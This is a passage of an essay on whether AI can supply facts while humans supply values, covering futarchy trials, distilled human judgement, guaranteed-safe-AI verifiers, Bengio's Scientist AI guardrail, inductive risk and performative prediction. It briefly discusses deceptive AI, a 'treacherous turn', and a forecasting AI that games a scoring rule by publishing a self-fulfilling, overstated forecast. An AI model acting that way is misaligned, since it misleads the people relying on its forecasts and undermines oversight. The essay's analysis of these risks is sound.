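I think Hanson's reply refutes the claim that futarchy cannot work at all, but his remedies have a political drawback, because prices are most reliable when decisions follow from them automatically. If a human council keeps a veto and uses it based on private information, its decisions reveal information again, as with the dam. The council could publish its reports before trading ends, but its members would also have to predict and disclose their reasons for any veto. So keeping a human check on the market would make the forecasts less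 reliable, and residents would need reliable forecasts to use that check well.

Dynomight doesn't want to abandon these markets either. He would like more of them, with people treating the results like observational statistics, as useful evidence but not enough to base a decision on.

### What happened in real trials?

Optimism, which runs a family of connected blockchains (shared digital ledgers), tested futarchy between March and June 2025. A market and Optimism's usual committee, the Grants Council, each chose five projects from the same list of 22 for grants of 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The aim was to increase "total value locked", the value of the assets users deposit in a project. About 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades using play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

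Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the market's choices gained about $32.5 million more than the council's. The two lists shared two projects, so the comparison rests on the other three from each. Nearly all the difference came from one of the market's choices, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's choices included the two best performers but also the worst.

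*InfoFi Domain*, a report based on the market operators' own experiments, presents the same trial as a triumph. It puts the gain at $61.50 per OP for futarchy and $0.28 for the council, a 219-fold advantage. But the ratio is so large because the council's gain was close to zero, at only $140,000 on 500,000 OP. One more point for Balancer & Beets in the council's ranking would have changed the ratio drastically.

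The forecasts were poor. Traders expected the five winning projects to gain about $239 million in total, and the actual figure was roughly $200 million lower. Optimism suspects this was partly because traders used play money and lost nothing by being too hopeful, and that some inflated their forecasts to win grants for particular projects. Traders predicted that Rocket Pool, the market's top choice, would gain $59 million, but it gained nothing under the official definition. There seems to have been some confusion about whether that definition covered deposits in Rocket Pool itself or the use of its token elsewhere, so some of the error was about what the organisers had chosen to measure.

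A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tested whether the grants had caused the growth. It compared projects just above and below the cut-off, where the market's forecasts were almost identical. Projects with grants seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts adjusted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, a real effect would have been hard to detect.

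The trial's design made this likely. Traders estimated how much each project would grow *if it received a grant*, and the grants went to the projects with the highest estimates. A project that was going to grow anyway would score well, even if the grant made no difference. The city in the earlier example avoids this mistake by comparing the same outcome with and without the barrier.

Futarchy has also governed projects with real money. MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, creates a "pass" market and a "fail" market for each proposal, and traders bet on whether the proposal would raise or lower the price of a project's token, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs 'one great success' to become Solana's go-to governance model*. The number of projects launched through MetaDAO and run by futarchy grew from two to eight in the last quarter of 2025, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO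 Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. One investment fund raised about $5.7 million but performed badly, and within months a proposal closed it and returned the remaining money to investors, according to Blockworks' *Umbra's ICO and MetaDAO's 'Unruggable' futarchy take center stage*.

MetaDAO shows that people will bind themselves to such a system when large sums are at stake. But it is a poor guide to government because its welfare measure is the token price, which token holders mostly agree they want to rise, while residents of a city disagree about what their welfare measure should include. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that even for tokens, someone can design a proposal that raises the "pass" price without creating any value, so the system still needs human reviewers.

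### AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel

Many value judgements are hard to turn into an index but fairly easy to make in particular cases. In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, an essay published on his own site in February 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposes that people set simple rules under which many AIs compete, and supply the judgements that determine which AIs win, instead of putting one AI in charge. One of his examples is futarchy with AIs doing much of the trading. The other is "distilled human judgement", in which a human jury studies a small sample of questions and the AIs answer all of them.

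In *Distilled Human Judgment*, a staff member at the Ethereum Foundation compares the method to grading homework. A teacher has 1,000 assignments but can grade only 100. AI models can propose grades for all 1,000, and she can compare their grades with her own 100 to decide which models to trust with the rest.

Suppose a city has 1,000 requests for flood repairs. Several AIs give each request a priority score from 0 to 100. The city then picks 100 requests at random, and a jury of residents visits the sites, hears from engineers and agrees on its own scores. The city rewards the AIs whose scores come closest to the jury's and uses their scores for the other 900 requests. An AI that favoured one district would lose to a rival that didn't, provided the bias showed up in the sample.

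This requires much less of the residents than a welfare index does, because they never have to say in general how much a wetland is worth compared with a road. Because the jury examines so few cases, the city can give it more time and better evidence on each.

But a random sample can easily miss something rare. If 1% of the requests concern the wetland, a sample of 100 will contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.99^100). An AI that gave wetlands no weight would then face no penalty. The city could deliberately include unusual cases, but somebody would have to know which cases mattered.

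A more basic difficulty with the scheme's division of work is that jurors judge whole cases. Their scores therefore reflect their beliefs about the facts as well as their values, and an AI wins by predicting those scores. Suppose the jurors underrate ten of the 100 requests because they don't understand how a blocked drain causes flooding further downhill. An AI that accounts for the flooding correctly will miss the jury's scores on those ten, so it will lose to one that reproduces the jurors' mistake and matches all 100. The mistake will then carry over to the other 900 requests.

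Jurors could avoid this by judging only values, for example by scoring each request as if the engineers' forecasts were right. That would bring the method closer to the division of labour, but the city would need a separate way to test the forecasts, such as a prediction market or a record of past accuracy.

When its staff member wrote about the method, the Ethereum Foundation was using it in two live competitions. In one, AI models had to divide funding among the open-source projects on which Ethereum depends. In the other, they had to identify "sybil" accounts, which are fake identities that one person controls. How much credit a project deserves is partly a value judgement, whereas whether an account is fake is a question of fact. The method treats both as human answers for an AI to predict. It therefore divides decisions by number rather than by kind, with humans making a few and AI making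 the rest.

### What is human judgement worth when prediction is cheap?

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have argued that people's contribution to decisions can become more valuable when AI supplies the facts at almost no cost. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, they treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction, and use "judgement" for the work of finding out what an action would be worth in a given situation. A decision combines prediction and judgement as in the expected utility formula, except that people don't know their own utilities until they have put effort into working them out.

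In their model, someone chooses between a safe action, which always has the same payoff, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the situation. For example, a patient might be deciding whether to have a treatment with unpleasant side effects. Her disease is equally likely to be slow or fast, and a test can predict which. Refusing treatment has a payoff of 0. For each type of disease, the treatment would be worth either 6 or −10 to her, depending on how she values extra time against the side effects. Until she thinks it through, she considers the two figures equally likely.

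| What the patient has | What she does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither test nor judgement | Refuses treatment | 0 |
| Test only | Refuses treatment | 0 |
| Judgement only | Accepts only if treatment is worth 6 for both types | 1.5 |
| Test and judgement | Accepts if treatment is worth 6 for her type | 3 |

Without judgement, the treatment has an average value of −2 whichever type she has, so the test alone can't help her. With judgement but no test, she will accept treatment only when it is worth 6 for both types. That has a probability of one quarter, so the average value is 1.5. With both the test and judgement, she has an even chance of finding that treatment is worth 6 for her type, so the average value is 3.

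The test therefore doubles the value of her judgement, from 1.5 to 3. If thinking the matter through took effort equivalent to losing 2, she would do it only with a test. The test also saves effort, because she has to consider only the type she has. Economists call prediction and judgement complements because having one makes the other more valuable.

Agrawal and his co-authors find that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement isn't too difficult. When there are very many possible situations, the effect of better prediction depends on whether it makes automating the decision worthwhile. A hospital that has worked out in advance what to do in each situation can let a machine recognise the situation and act, so no one needs to exercise judgement at the time.

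In a related paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence: Prediction versus Judgment* (2019), the three economists show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would make those decisions better. Deciding takes attention, so people may prefer a slightly worse decision that takes no effort. Residents of the city could therefore lose their part in many small decisions just because taking part was rarely worth giving up an evening.

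The economists also expect machines to learn some judgement from data. In their book *Prediction Machines* (2018), they say that an AI that sees enough human decisions can learn to predict what people would decide, although this is harder for rare situations. A hospital with the records of 50,000 earlier patients might use an AI to predict quite accurately whether the next patient would accept treatment, so the AI would be forecasting her value judgement just as it might forecast her blood pressure.

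At that point the model no longer explains why a human should be involved. Judgement has value in the model because it improves decisions, so once a machine can predict that judgement more cheaply, a human adds value only where the machine is wrong. A patient might still want to choose for herself because it is her life, but the model's payoffs don't include that reason.

### Can engineers build the division into AI?

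A superintelligence might find plans that no jury or trader could understand or evaluate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, addresses this kind of problem with a family of designs that have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what remains uncertain. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a proof, which people can audit, that the AI will satisfy the specification if the world model is correct.

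If an AI controlled the gates of the city's reservoir, the world model would describe rainfall, the river and the gates. The specification might require the yearly chance of the river rising above four metres to stay below 1 in 1,000. The AI could propose any method of operating the gates, however complicated, but engineers would use the method only if there were a valid proof that it met the limit.

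Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a fairly simple computer program can do it one step at a time. So the council could rely on a plan that none of its members understood, without trusting the AI that produced it. This is an advantage over judging an AI by its record, because a deceptive AI can build a good record but cannot get an invalid proof past a sound checker.

However, the proof covers only the world model. If the model leaves out landslides and one blocks the river, the city will flood even though every step of the proof was correct. People would have to judge whether the world model was good enough, and that would be enormously hard for a model of a whole city. They could test its predictions, but those about rare events or the distant future would be as hard to test as any other forecast of that kind.

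Humans supply the values through the specification. They don't have to assign the utilities in the expected utility formula, only draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable effects. This is easier, but it leaves the AI free to choose among all the plans that meet the specification. For example, two reservoir plans could both meet the flood limit, even if one saved money by drying out farms and the other spared the farms at a higher cost. The limit itself also needs justifying, since residents might prefer a risk of 1 in 500 if it left enough money for a hospital.

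*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes an earlier, similar design that gives people a further decision. Stakeholders receive reports on where the world would head with and without a proposed policy. They then decide collectively, perhaps by a weighted majority vote, whether to put the policy into effect. This would let residents reject the plan that dries out the farms, as long as the reports mentioned the farms.

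Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The approach suits narrow systems with well-understood physics, such as a reservoir, much better than it suits a city's housing or schools, because nobody has a mathematical model of those good enough to make proofs about it useful.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no aims of its own. Most AI companies are building agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. A Scientist AI would only try to understand the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To avoid overconfidence, it would keep several theories when the evidence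 didn't clearly favor one.

This comes closer than the other designs to a pure supplier of factual judgements. If it worked, it would also ease the worry about a treacherous turn, since a system with no aims has no reason to wait for a chance to turn on people. It is unclear whether training can produce such a system. Developers would have to make sure that a very capable predictor didn't acquire aims as a side effect of learning to predict, and such aims might be hard to detect from its answers.

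Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. People would have to define "harm" and choose the limit. If opening a reservoir gate early would gain the city 5 units but could cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss exceeds the gain once the chance of harm passes 0.5%. A 1% limit would allow some actions that residents would reject based on their values, and a 0.1% limit would block many that they would want.

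In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI of this kind. Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI are both still research programmes, and neither has produced a system that could advise on the full range of a city's decisions.

Even a Scientist AI that worked perfectly could become part of an agent. Someone could ask it which of a thousand actions was most likely to make them rich, take that action, report the result and ask again. If a short program repeated the question, the program and the unchanged AI would together be pursuing a goal. Keeping the AI to facts would therefore depend on who was allowed to ask it questions and what they did with the answers, which the AI's design alone cannot determine.

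## Can factual findings be free of value judgements?

Futarchy and Scientist AI both assume that a forecaster can deliver findings with no values in them. Philosophers of science call this the value-free ideal, meaning that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. Most specialists now reject the ideal, according to the philosopher Matthew Brown, though the debate isn't completely settled. The best-known argument against it concerns what experts do when the evidence falls short of proof, as it nearly always does, and it applies even if the experts are unbiased and honest.

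### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its classic form in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He first set aside some weaker arguments. Scientists do choose which problems to study, and they do have human feelings, but a defender of value-free science can reply that scientists choose a problem before the science begins and that a good scientist keeps her feelings out of it.

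Rudner's own argument is about accepting and rejecting hypotheses, the central business of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

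The risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one is called inductive risk. The expected utility formula shows how it sets a standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, C1 the cost of acting on the claim if it is false, and C2 the cost of not acting on it if it is true. Then:

Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C1

Expected cost of not acting = p × C2

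Acting is better when its expected cost is lower, which happens when:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to ban a chemical that might cause cancer, and leaving a harmful chemical on sale is nine times as bad as banning a harmless one. The regulator should ban the chemical once the probability that it is harmful passes a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, even though it is probably harmless. The thresholds for Rudner's examples differ widely when calculated with invented figures for how bad each error would be.

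| Claim and action | C1 | C2 | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical causes cancer, so ban it | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The buckles are sound, so ship them | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The drug contains no lethal dose, so sell it | 999 | 1 | 99.9% |

The rule for the flood barrier was the same formula in a different form, with C1 = 10 (the price of an unnecessary barrier) and C2 = 90 (the loss from a flood minus the price of the barrier).

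An expert who announces that a chemical causes cancer, or that the evidence is too weak to say so, has applied some threshold of evidence, and that threshold reflects a view of how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger. Two toxicologists could agree that the probability is 15% and still give the regulator opposite answers because they set different thresholds.

An AI that gives yes-or-no answers is in the same position. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of a bank that uses AI to decide who is creditworthy. The bank may care less about assessing each applicant correctly than about avoiding bad loans, even if that means turning away many people who would have repaid. If a default costs the bank nine times what it earns from a good loan, it should lend only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying. The AI will then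 label an applicant with an 85% chance "not creditworthy". This apparent fact about her depends on the bank's costs, and a lender that cared more about her prospects would have set a different threshold.

### Values in the laboratory

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take inductive risks not only at the final step but also when they design a study, record the data and interpret the results. If she is right, a government couldn't keep values out of the scientists' work by taking only the final step away from them. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants.

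Toxicologists feed dioxin to one group of rats and none to another, then compare how many in each group develop cancer. Some rats in both groups will get cancer anyway, so the scientists need a standard of statistical significance to decide when a difference is too large to put down to chance. At the usual 5% level, about one in twenty studies of a harmless chemical would seem to show an effect. A stricter standard would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects lead to weak regulation, which harms people's health. Scientists can reduce both errors at once only with a better study, and even a standard two-year study of 200 rats has cost about $3 million.

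Reading the results also took judgement. Three sets of pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study that Dow Chemical published in 1978 and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the third reading in 1990. The seven pathologists who did it applied new standards meant to make classification clearer, but they still disagreed and had to settle cases by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its regulation of dioxin.

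A pathologist who calls every borderline liver growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancers. The usual remedy is to hide each rat's dose from the pathologist, so that errors fall evenly on every group. This couldn't fully work in the dioxin study because the higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers, and those livers had most of the borderline growths.

The scientists then had to decide whether dioxin has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which might suggest a threshold. But each group contained only 50 rats, so an extra 1% getting cancer would be half a rat on average, which no test could detect. In a population of a million people, an extra 1% would be 10,000 cases. Douglas finds both interpretations plausible, but countries that assumed a threshold allowed about a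 hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as those that didn't.

Douglas insists that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument in science. In her account, values affect how much evidence a scientist should demand but aren't evidence themselves. They hardly matter where error is very unlikely or would affect nobody outside the field. But governments mostly ask for advice on subjects where error is a real possibility and would affect people outside the field.

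### Would it help to report only probabilities?

The obvious reply is that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) uses the example of a polio vaccine that might still contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the doctor should use it only if it is at least 99.9% likely to be safe, while the vet needs only 95%. If the probability is 99%, a scientist who accepts the vaccine as safe misleads the doctor, and one who rejects it misleads the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each compare it with their own threshold.

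Jeffrey thought this was even clearer for scientific laws, which people use in so many ways that there is no single answer to how bad it would be to accept one wrongly. He concluded that scientists should supply probabilities and leave decisions to the people they affect. The proposed division of labour between AI and humans is the same, but Jeffrey described it half a century before anyone could try it with a machine.

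Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Since accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, reporting a probability does too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. For example, there was no satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how likely they are. He wrote that these difficulties "may be fatal" to his account, though he didn't think they could rescue Rudner's.

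Both seem partly right. Someone can be 99% confident of a claim without first accepting a further claim about her confidence, so having a probability doesn't by itself require a value judgement. But publishing a probability is an action, and how long a scientist should keep checking the figure before she releases it depends on what would happen if it were wrong.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) offers a more flexible version of Jeffrey's reply. Gregor Betz, a philosopher, defends the ideal on democratic grounds, arguing that if experts build their own moral views into their findings, a few people end up setting goals that everyone should have a say in. He agrees that scientists can't draw a plain conclusion from uncertain evidence without taking an inductive risk, but denies that policymakers need plain conclusions. Scientists can report a range, or say what follows from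 each assumption. They could tell a government that dioxin has a safe dose if there is a threshold, and that every dose carries some risk if there isn't. They could also show how the answer changes with the standard of significance. Betz points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tells its authors to express uncertainty in ways like these.

In a later book that Betz quotes, Douglas objects that an estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that deciding to ignore this possibility is a moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as certain as "Africa is larger than Australia", which everyone takes for granted in every decision. He argues that anyone who still worries about error in such a claim might as well doubt that the external world exists.

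His reply probably succeeds in principle, but such certainty can make a claim useless. "The river will rise by between zero and twelve metres" is almost certain, but no council could use it to plan a barrier. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and how much to hedge is one of them. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers face another when they must report their results in a set form. The IPCC, for instance, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66% and "about as likely as not" for those between 33% and 66%. An author whose evidence supports a probability between 60% and 70% has to choose one of the phrases, and might reasonably ask which mistake would do more harm.

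AI can avoid much of this. It doesn't have to reduce its beliefs to a phrase or a short summary, and it can answer the doctor and the vet separately. If a regulator doubts one of its assumptions, it can redo the whole analysis without that assumption in minutes, while a panel of toxicologists would need months. So the simplest version of the argument, that experts must turn a probability into a verdict, hardly applies to an AI that reports probabilities.

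The versions of the argument that concern earlier stages have more force. An AI that learned from the 1978 reading of the rat livers would give a different probability of cancer from one that learned from the 1990 reading, and neither figure would show how a pathologist had classified the borderline growths. Susienka points out that people choose and label the data AI learns from, and that those who see only its output easily forget this. An AI could reduce the problem by reporting results for both readings, provided someone had kept the slides.

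An AI must also decide how much to investigate. Suppose it puts the chance that a chemical causes cancer at 9%, and a further study would settle the question. If wrongly leaving the chemical on sale would mean a loss of 9 units, the regulator's best choice without the study is to leave it on sale, with an expected loss of 0.81 units. The study is then worth at most 0.81 units. If that mistake would mean a loss of only 1 unit, the study is worth at most 0.09 units. An AI with limited time therefore can't sensibly choose what to investigate without some idea of what people care about.

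People could, however, tell the AI how bad each kind of error would be for them, and let it use that information to decide what to investigate but not what probability to report. Values would still guide the research, as they do when a government funds cancer studies before studies of beetles, but the AI would report a 9% chance as 9% whoever asked. This separates facts from values less fully than the value-free ideal does, but it may be enough for the division of labour.

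### Who chooses the questions?

The choice of what an AI investigates matters because true answers to the wrong questions can still lead to a bad decision. In the 1970s and 1980s, regulators mostly studied whether chemicals caused cancer. Douglas explains that they assumed cancer was the most sensitive effect, so a limit strict enough to prevent it would prevent every other harm. Whether this holds for dioxin is debated. If dioxin causes other harms at lower doses, a regulator who asked only about cancer could have received correct answers and still set the limit too high.

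Rudner's opponents would say that choosing a question comes before the research and doesn't affect the findings themselves. That is a fair defence of the findings, but it is less reassuring to people who have to act on them, because a report that covers only some of a policy's effects will favour policies whose harms it leaves out. Suppose residents ask an AI how a flood barrier would affect house prices, and nobody asks about the fishermen downstream. Even if every number in the AI's report is right, the fishermen could lose their livelihoods without anyone having decided that they should.

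In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) accepts that values determine which questions are significant and which evidence is relevant, and holds that society should make those choices. He proposes that advisers state the values behind their advice as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages to suit different social goals. An AI could do this far more thoroughly than a committee. It might prepare one plan for residents who care most about the old town, another for those who want low taxes and a third for the fishermen, and list the effects left out of each plan. But it couldn't list every effect of a barrier, so it would still need a standard for deciding which effects were worth mentioning.

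### Words that describe and judge at once

Even when people choose the question, they may phrase it with a word that carries a value judgement. Philosophers call such words thick concepts, a term from Bernard Williams. The standard example is "cruel". Calling a teacher cruel both describes how he treats his pupils and condemns it. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam used such words to argue that facts and values are often too entangled to separate.

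Putnam argued that "cruel" can't be split into a factual part, such as "causes great suffering", and a negative attitude towards it, because no purely factual part picks out the right cases. Surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain but weren't usually cruel, and a person can be very cruel to someone without causing any obvious pain. To know which new cases count as cruel, you have to understand what people find objectionable about cruelty, so the value judgement helps determine what the word describes.

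Value judgements are easier to remove from some questions than from others. "Is the dam safe?" sounds purely factual but contains a value judgement that is fairly easy to remove. A dam is safe if its chance of failing is low enough, so an AI can report that the chance is 1 in 5,000 a year and let the residents decide whether that is low enough. American regulators do something similar with chemicals that damage DNA. They assume that no dose is completely safe and set what Douglas describes as an acceptable level of risk, one extra case of cancer for every million people exposed over a lifetime.

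"Is this prison cruel?" is harder to handle in the same way. An AI could report how many hours prisoners spend alone and how many harm themselves, but people would disagree about whether these figures captured what they meant by "cruel". It could instead predict whether people would call the prison cruel after visiting it. That would be a factual prediction, but someone would have to choose the people, and prisoners might use the word differently from guards. "Poverty", "health" and "fairness" raise similar problems, and any measure of a country's welfare will rely on at least some of these concepts.

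Putnam's argument still allows AI to decide many factual questions while humans decide the values. Even if nobody can define cruelty in neutral terms, people can agree that prisoners spend 22 hours a day in their cells and disagree about whether that is cruel. An AI that reported the 22 hours would be useful to them. The danger is that it reports "no cruel treatment" and people take this for the same kind of finding as the 22 hours.

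### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Neutral wording doesn't help with forecasts that affect the outcome they predict. Suppose a respected AI publishes the chance that customers will all rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank this month. The more the forecast worries customers, the more likely a run becomes.

| Published forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run once customers have read it |
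|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% |

If the AI publishes a 5% chance that the bank will fail, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it publishes 95%, they panic and the chance really is 95%. A forecast of 50% would also be accurate, but a slightly different forecast would push the real chance further from 50%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.0475 for both 5% and 95%, so accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer either. But whoever chooses the forecast also chooses whether the bank is likely to survive. Publishing nothing may not be neutral either, because customers used to a monthly forecast could take its absence as bad news.

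*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, develops a general theory of predictions like these. A familiar case is a lender that charges people higher interest because it predicts they will default, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performatively stable if it is still the best prediction for the world it has helped to create. In the example, 5% and 95% are both stable. A forecaster that kept updating its estimate in response to what customers did would drift towards 5% if it started below 50%, and towards 95% if it started above.

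They also showed that there is only one stable prediction if people's reactions are mild enough. For a simple forecast under the Brier score, this means that raising the published figure by one point must always move the true chance by less than one point. The bank example fails this condition because raising the forecast from 5% to 95% raises the true chance by 90 points. Most forecasts meet it easily. For example, predicting a river's level doesn't change the level, though it might change what people living beside the river do.

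Rewarding an AI for accuracy can make matters worse. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied scoring rules, such as the Brier score, that reward honesty as long as the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Suppose that at another bank the chance of a run is 30% plus half of whatever the AI publishes. The only forecast that matches the true chance is 60%, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If the AI publishes 100% instead, the true chance rises to 80% and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. The AI scores better with a forecast that is 20 points too high and makes the run more likely, because a run that is closer to certain is easier to predict.

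Oesterheld and his colleagues found that if a question has only two possible answers and the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to one that comes true. No rule can guarantee this for questions with more than two answers. Even a perfect rule would only make the AI choose a forecast that comes true, so at the first bank it would still have to choose between 5% and 95%. Public prices in betting markets can influence events just as an AI's forecasts can.

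It would be better for the AI to give officials the whole table privately, so that they could see how customers would react to each forecast and choose which to publish. Few people would find that choice hard for a sound bank, but other cases are harder. For example, a forecast that a declining neighbourhood will recover might come true by attracting buyers who price out the current residents. Whether to publish that forecast is a value judgement about the neighbourhood, so under the division of labour humans should make it, and they can do so only if they know that the forecast would affect the outcome.

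### How have human institutions drawn the line?

People tried to separate facts from values in public decisions long before AI. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. Scientists on each side of a technical dispute would argue their case and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist-judges from neighbouring fields. The judges would publish their conclusions about the facts but make no policy recommendations. A presidential advisory group supported a trial in 1976, but the full court never became part of American government.

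In the late 1970s, Minnesota farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line, and the governor proposed a science court to examine its effects on health and safety. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether anybody needed the line, and the two sides never agreed on what the court should decide. A ruling that the line was safe would have appeared to settle the dispute without addressing the farmers' main complaint. The court could have separated facts from values within a question, but it had no way to choose a question that both sides would accept.

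Denver handled a dispute about police bullets much better. In 1974 the city's police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact and are more likely to stop an attacker. Civil liberties groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Each side brought ballistics experts to public hearings, and the experts ended up arguing about which bullet was "best", even though they could not determine that from ballistics.

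Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), describe how they and their colleagues broke the deadlock. They identified three things that people cared about: how well a bullet stopped an attacker, how badly it injured him, and how much it endangered bystanders. City officials and representatives of the public then rated 30 hypothetical bullets that varied in these respects, which revealed how much weight each person gave to each of them. Separately, ballistics and medical experts estimated how 80 real bullets would perform in the same three respects, without saying which they preferred. The researchers combined the two sets of judgements in a simple formula:

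Overall score = (weight × stopping power) + (weight × low injury) + (weight × low danger to bystanders)

Because people weighted the three considerations differently, the researchers weighted all three equally. They used the formula to find a bullet that stopped attackers more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. It also caused less injury than the bullet the police had asked for. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

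The method replaced loaded words with measurable quantities. "Severity of injury", for example, became the chance that a man shot in the torso would die within two weeks. That gave the experts a question they could answer, but it meant that a bullet that paralysed people counted as no worse than one that left a scar. Denver was also lucky that the chosen bullet beat the old one in all three respects, so it would have scored higher whatever weights people had used. If a more effective bullet had always caused worse injuries, the decision to weight everything equally would have determined the choice, and people who cared most about injuries might not have accepted it.

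American regulators needed a method for making hundreds of decisions, and political pressure made the need urgent. In 1981, after a change of administration, new officials at the Environmental Protection Agency revised an assessment of formaldehyde. They removed the highest estimates of its risk and played down studies in which it had given rats cancer. In 1983 the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which distinguished risk assessment from risk management. In assessment, scientists identify a hazard, estimate how its effects vary with the dose and how much of it people are exposed to, and combine these findings into a description of the risk. In management, officials decide what to do about the risk, taking costs and politics into account.

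The council recognised that assessment involved policy choices. Assessors had to make assumptions where the science didn't provide an answer, including whether a chemical has a threshold. The council recommended that agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance, so that an official couldn't change an assumption in a single case because she disliked the result. It thought assessors and managers needed to talk, so it didn't ask for them to work in separate organisations.

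Critics think the line still gave a false impression. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that scientists and officials used it to pretend that all thought about consequences belonged to management. It adds that anyone with enough money can usually find a qualified expert to make a reasonable case for a different method or more data. A company can therefore fight a regulation by disputing the science, without ever mentioning what the regulation would cost. Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, likewise concludes that nobody can claim risk assessment is value-free, and that the process should change to account for this.

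The Research Council's own later reports moved partly in that direction. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that the people affected by a decision help define the problem from the beginning, instead of receiving a finished assessment. *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that agencies identify their options before assessing the risks, so that the assessment would help them choose. It also recommended that they state their default assumptions and explain when they would depart from them. Both reports kept the distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, but recommended that assessors and managers work together more at the start.

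Central banks have put the division into practice on the largest scale. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target, now 2% a year, and a committee at the Bank of England has chosen the interest rates to meet it. The committee does more than give expert advice, because its decisions take effect. In return, the Bank has to account for the results. Statisticians outside the Bank publish the inflation rate every month, and if the rate is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write a public letter explaining why.

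Firms and workers set prices and wages partly according to the inflation they expect, so a trusted forecast of 2% helps to produce inflation of 2%. Forecasting alone can't settle which self-fulfilling forecast would be best, but the Bank doesn't have to decide that by itself because elected politicians have already chosen the target.

But experts who are given a single number as a target still have to make many value judgements. When British inflation passed 11% in October 2022, the committee had to decide how quickly to bring it back to 2%. Higher interest rates would bring it down sooner but put more people out of work. The government's instructions mention growth and employment but don't specify how many job losses a faster return would justify. Economists at the Bank made that choice, much as Simon's theory of administration would predict when people are given a vague end and left to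 choose the means.

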